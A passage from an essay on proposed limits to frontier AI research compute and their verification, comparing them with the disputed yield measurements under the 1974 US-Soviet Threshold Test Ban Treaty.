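Publishing how a company divides its compute would give away some commercial information. A rival that knew the company's revenue and approximate number of chips could estimate how much it earns per chip from the share of compute that serves customers. A sudden rise in the share used for research could reveal that a new model was coming. The logs, which contain the most sensitive information, would go only to the auditor, and the sample of described projects would leave out capabilities research.

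Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less necessary than the audit. As with a pledge based on METR's time horizon, an auditor could tell competitors only whether each company was within the cap, but the competitors would then not know how close each company was to it.

Companies outside the agreement could carry on as before. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures will let a company prove it is slowing down, and that this will start a "race to the top". They also hope that a law will eventually bind the other companies. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. She finds that nobody in Washington seems to know how large a lead would be enough.

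ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. They would therefore slow down too if American companies produced less for them to copy, so a year's delay might not put China ahead, even though it is longer than the current gap. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

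The United States also has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to an estimate in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If Chinese developers spent 66% of their compute on capabilities research and American developers spent only 15%, the American total would still be about twice as large (9 × 0.15 = 1.35, against 0.66). This comparison treats each country as one developer, though. If China pooled its compute while four equal American companies worked separately, each company would have only about half as much for this research as China. Parrack lists pooling among the objections to his argument, along with a failure of the export controls that limit China's supply of chips.

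### Interest without adoption

Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard inconvenient safety policies, is also sceptical of limits on what goes into AI research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he says these limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and with limits on how much progress they may make at a time. A compute share is harder to measure than he suggests, because even though chip-hours are fairly easy to count, it is hard to decide which of them improve a model.

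No developer was known to have adopted the cap or published a verified disclosure by early December. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested Meta might move more of its compute from research to serving users. That would shift Meta's compute in the direction Larsen and Dean want, but Zuckerberg named no percentage and offered no audit. Leicht adds that cynics might see little sacrifice in it, because Meta has been better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Anthropic chose to limit time instead, with its delay and its 14-day wait, while OpenAI argued for perplexity. Developers that adopted the cap together would face the same antitrust risk as in any other joint slowdown.

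## The nuclear test limit that rested on a disputed measurement

The proposals to limit perplexity and research compute are too new for anyone to know what would happen if developers adopted one and then disagreed about a measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a disagreement over nuclear tests. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They then argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit, but as far as the evidence shows, both countries continued to observe it.

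### A limit both sides could afford

Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but in 1976 each separately announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For more than 14 years, the limit was therefore close to a voluntary commitment tied to one number. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, notes that international law still obliged each country not to defeat the treaty's purpose unless it indicated that it wouldn't ratify.

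Van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe in *The Politics of Verification* how the negotiators arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the negotiators chose 150 mainly because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. The United States could no longer hold its largest tests in Nevada anyway, since they caused damage in Las Vegas.

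The limit also did not take effect until the end of March 1976. Until then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. By then, each side probably had most of the data it wanted from very large explosions.

### From a tremor to a yield

Distant seismic stations record the waves from an underground explosion, and seismologists calculate a magnitude from the height of those waves. Magnitude is logarithmic, so one more unit means waves ten times as high. They then convert the magnitude into a yield using a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known yield.

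The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, because the Soviet Union had announced few of its yields. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of *P waves*, the compression waves that American monitors relied on. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits them well. A bomb exploded there therefore produces a stronger signal at distant monitors than the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

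Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where *M* is the P-wave magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Kazakhstan: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The Nevada formula dates from 1981 and applies to well-contained explosions below the water table. The Kazakhstan formula dates from 1992, after the dispute had ended.

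Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Kazakhstan formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, or about 158 kilotons, which is close enough to the 150-kiloton limit that ordinary measurement error could explain the excess.

During the dispute, American analysts had to use a formula like the first one and subtract a *bias correction* from the magnitude to allow for the difference in rock. The government kept its exact formula secret, but the public one shows how much the result depended on the correction.

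| Treatment of a magnitude of 6.1 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 491 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.20 subtracted | 278 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.35 subtracted | 182 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.45 subtracted | 137 kilotons |
| Kazakhstan formula | 158 kilotons |

Each tenth of a unit changes the estimate by about a third, so a disagreement over two or three tenths could determine whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating.

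The United States had evidence of the problem from one of its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons. *Rayleigh waves*, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, offered another check. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, compared P waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, P waves gave yields three to four times as high as Rayleigh waves did. The two agreed after a correction of about 0.35 for the Soviet Union's Arctic site and about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

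### "Likely" violations

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2 and say the evidence already supported at least 0.4. The panel's caution reduced the risk that the United States would miss a violation, but made legal tests near the limit look like violations.

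From 1981, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the test limit. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated the violations as established.

There were two main arguments for the charge. One was that the largest Soviet tests had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but this argument depended on the size of the correction. The other was that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk grew markedly about two years after the limit took effect, as though the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions other possible explanations for the increase. The site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

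Officials also misused the random error in the measurements. American methods had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, which means that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might have been 300. But a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 of getting a reading of 150 or less. If it tested at 200 kilotons, the chance would be about 21% for one test but about 1 in 2,600 for five in a row, so random error would be unlikely to hide repeated breaches.

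Seismologists could also have reduced the random error by combining different kinds of wave. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is 2^(1/√Z), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But repeating or combining measurements does not remove a bias they share. If the correction is too small, every P-wave estimate will be too high.

Countries that keep to a limit will sometimes appear to break it, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will give readings above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed it. This is strong evidence against the charge of Soviet violations, because the same readings would imply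 that the United States had also broken the limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

Critics of the official estimates did not fully agree. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 and calculated that the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction but a different formula, and got about 175 for the largest tests. They suspected small errors in the formula or local differences in the rock, and added that a 175-kiloton test would have given the Soviet Union no technical advantage over a 150-kiloton one. The evidence therefore cannot show that every Soviet test was legal, but it does not support the idea that the Soviet Union tested at two or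 three times the limit.

### A charge that outlasted its evidence

The American government increased its bias correction several times as evidence accumulated. It had revised its position again by May 1986, according to partly censored congressional testimony that Evernden and Marsh quote. Yet a presidential report in March 1987 again found a "likely violation", and in June 1988 the director of the arms control agency said the evidence had become stronger. When Congress asked him to explain, he treated uncertainty about a breach as evidence of one, arguing that the United States considered violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

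In February 1990, the government softened the charge to say that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute had never been mainly about measurement. In their view, officials who wanted to continue nuclear testing kept the verification question open because settling it would have led to demands for a complete ban.

Neither van der Vink nor Paine was a neutral observer. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had supported American scientists running seismic stations near the Soviet site. But they also quote a Defense Department official responsible for nuclear policy, who wrote soon after leaving the government in 1988 that some of his colleagues welcomed spending time on monitoring methods that would be useless for verifying a complete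 ban. A metric can therefore remain in dispute long after most specialists agree on it if one side benefits from the doubt.

### Each side measures the other's bomb

The original treaty tried to address the measurement problem by requiring each country to give the other the yields of two tests from every distinct testing area, so that seismologists could fit a formula to the local rock. But this exchange was due only on ratification, and the Senate held back partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Many experts also doubted the value of Soviet figures that no American could check.

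The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that in 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats resolve this impasse. That December the governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure at least one explosion at the other's site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that the yields were to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, and that the two sides had earlier failed to agree on a method.

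The United States wanted to measure yields with CORRTEX, a system in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and the speed at which this happens indicates the yield. The Reagan administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could do equally well once the test sites had been calibrated. With CORRTEX, a one-metre error in the distance to the cable can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

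The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present. CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, using the kind of method American officials had called unreliable, measured 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty. TASS enjoyed the irony, but these accounts record no formal complaint from the Soviet government, and the American negotiator said neither side had a problem with the result. Both were now willing to accept that a legal test could give a reading slightly above the limit.

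The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiments also gave American seismologists an independently measured Soviet explosion to check their formula against. Outsiders gained less, because the American government refused to publish the Soviet test's yield even though the Soviet Union had given permission.

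In June 1990 the two countries agreed on a new protocol, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to FAS. The protocol provided for CORRTEX-type yield measurements, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. It thus included both sides' preferred methods. The treaty was still in force in 2007, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), though by then both countries had stopped testing. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the new rules took effect, so inspections under the protocol cannot explain why the Soviet Union had observed the limit.

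### Why the limit survived the dispute

The simplest explanation is that the limit restricted neither side much. Both had tested their largest new warheads in advance, and more accurate missiles later reduced the need for very high yields. Weapons designers could also learn a lot from smaller tests. A 10-kiloton limit would have given each government a much stronger reason to cheat and to use the other's apparent cheating as an excuse.

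A large violation would also have been hard to hide, because stations around the world detect any explosion of 150 kilotons, even without the responsible country's cooperation. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected to notice sustained cheating and thought a single undetected breach would have little military value.

Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision known as the "whoops" clause. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), they also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring and to consult regularly about any questions.

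Finally, the United States did not respond to the apparent violations by exceeding the limit itself. In the repeated game described earlier, one false alarm ended restraint permanently. Here the alarms continued for years, but the United States protested, withheld ratification and resisted stricter limits. This set back supporters of a complete test ban but left the 150-kiloton limit in place. A single case cannot show which of these conditions was essential.

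### How far the comparison reaches AI

The technical dispute had a correct answer, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. Chemists can determine a bomb's yield to within about 10% from its radioactive products, and seismologists can check their formulas against such results. Perplexity scores from different companies could be made comparable, but there is no physical quantity of intelligence to check them against. Two developers could copy the Joint Verification Experiment by letting an auditor run both tests on one model from each company. They would learn whether one test consistently gives higher readings, but not which test better reflects the danger.

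A calibration would also go out of date much faster in AI. The rock under Semipalatinsk hardly changes, so measurements made there in 1988 improved estimates of tests from ten years earlier. A new tokeniser or training method could make an AI calibration useless within months. The test ban dispute lasted about 14 years, and even a dispute a tenth as long would span several generations of models.

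The test limit had only two parties, and each needed to understand one rival's test sites. The six companies that signed the White House Accord form 15 pairs, and any pair could disagree over a measurement. A common auditor would need only six calibrations, one for each company, but all six companies would have to trust the auditor.

Commercial rivalry also makes restraint more expensive for AI developers than it was for the superpowers. Neither superpower lost sales by keeping its tests below 150 kilotons, and neither had a commercial need for larger explosions each year. A limit on the most capable AI models would restrict the products that earn developers their money, and they would lose more as the models they could otherwise have built improved. Outsiders would also find a breach harder to detect, because a training run produces no signal that stations around the world can record.

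Developers could still copy two features of the treaty fairly easily. They could agree in advance how to treat a small or accidental breach, so that a single high reading would not end the agreement. They could also exchange calibration data before anyone signs rather than after, because they may be unwilling to sign without it.
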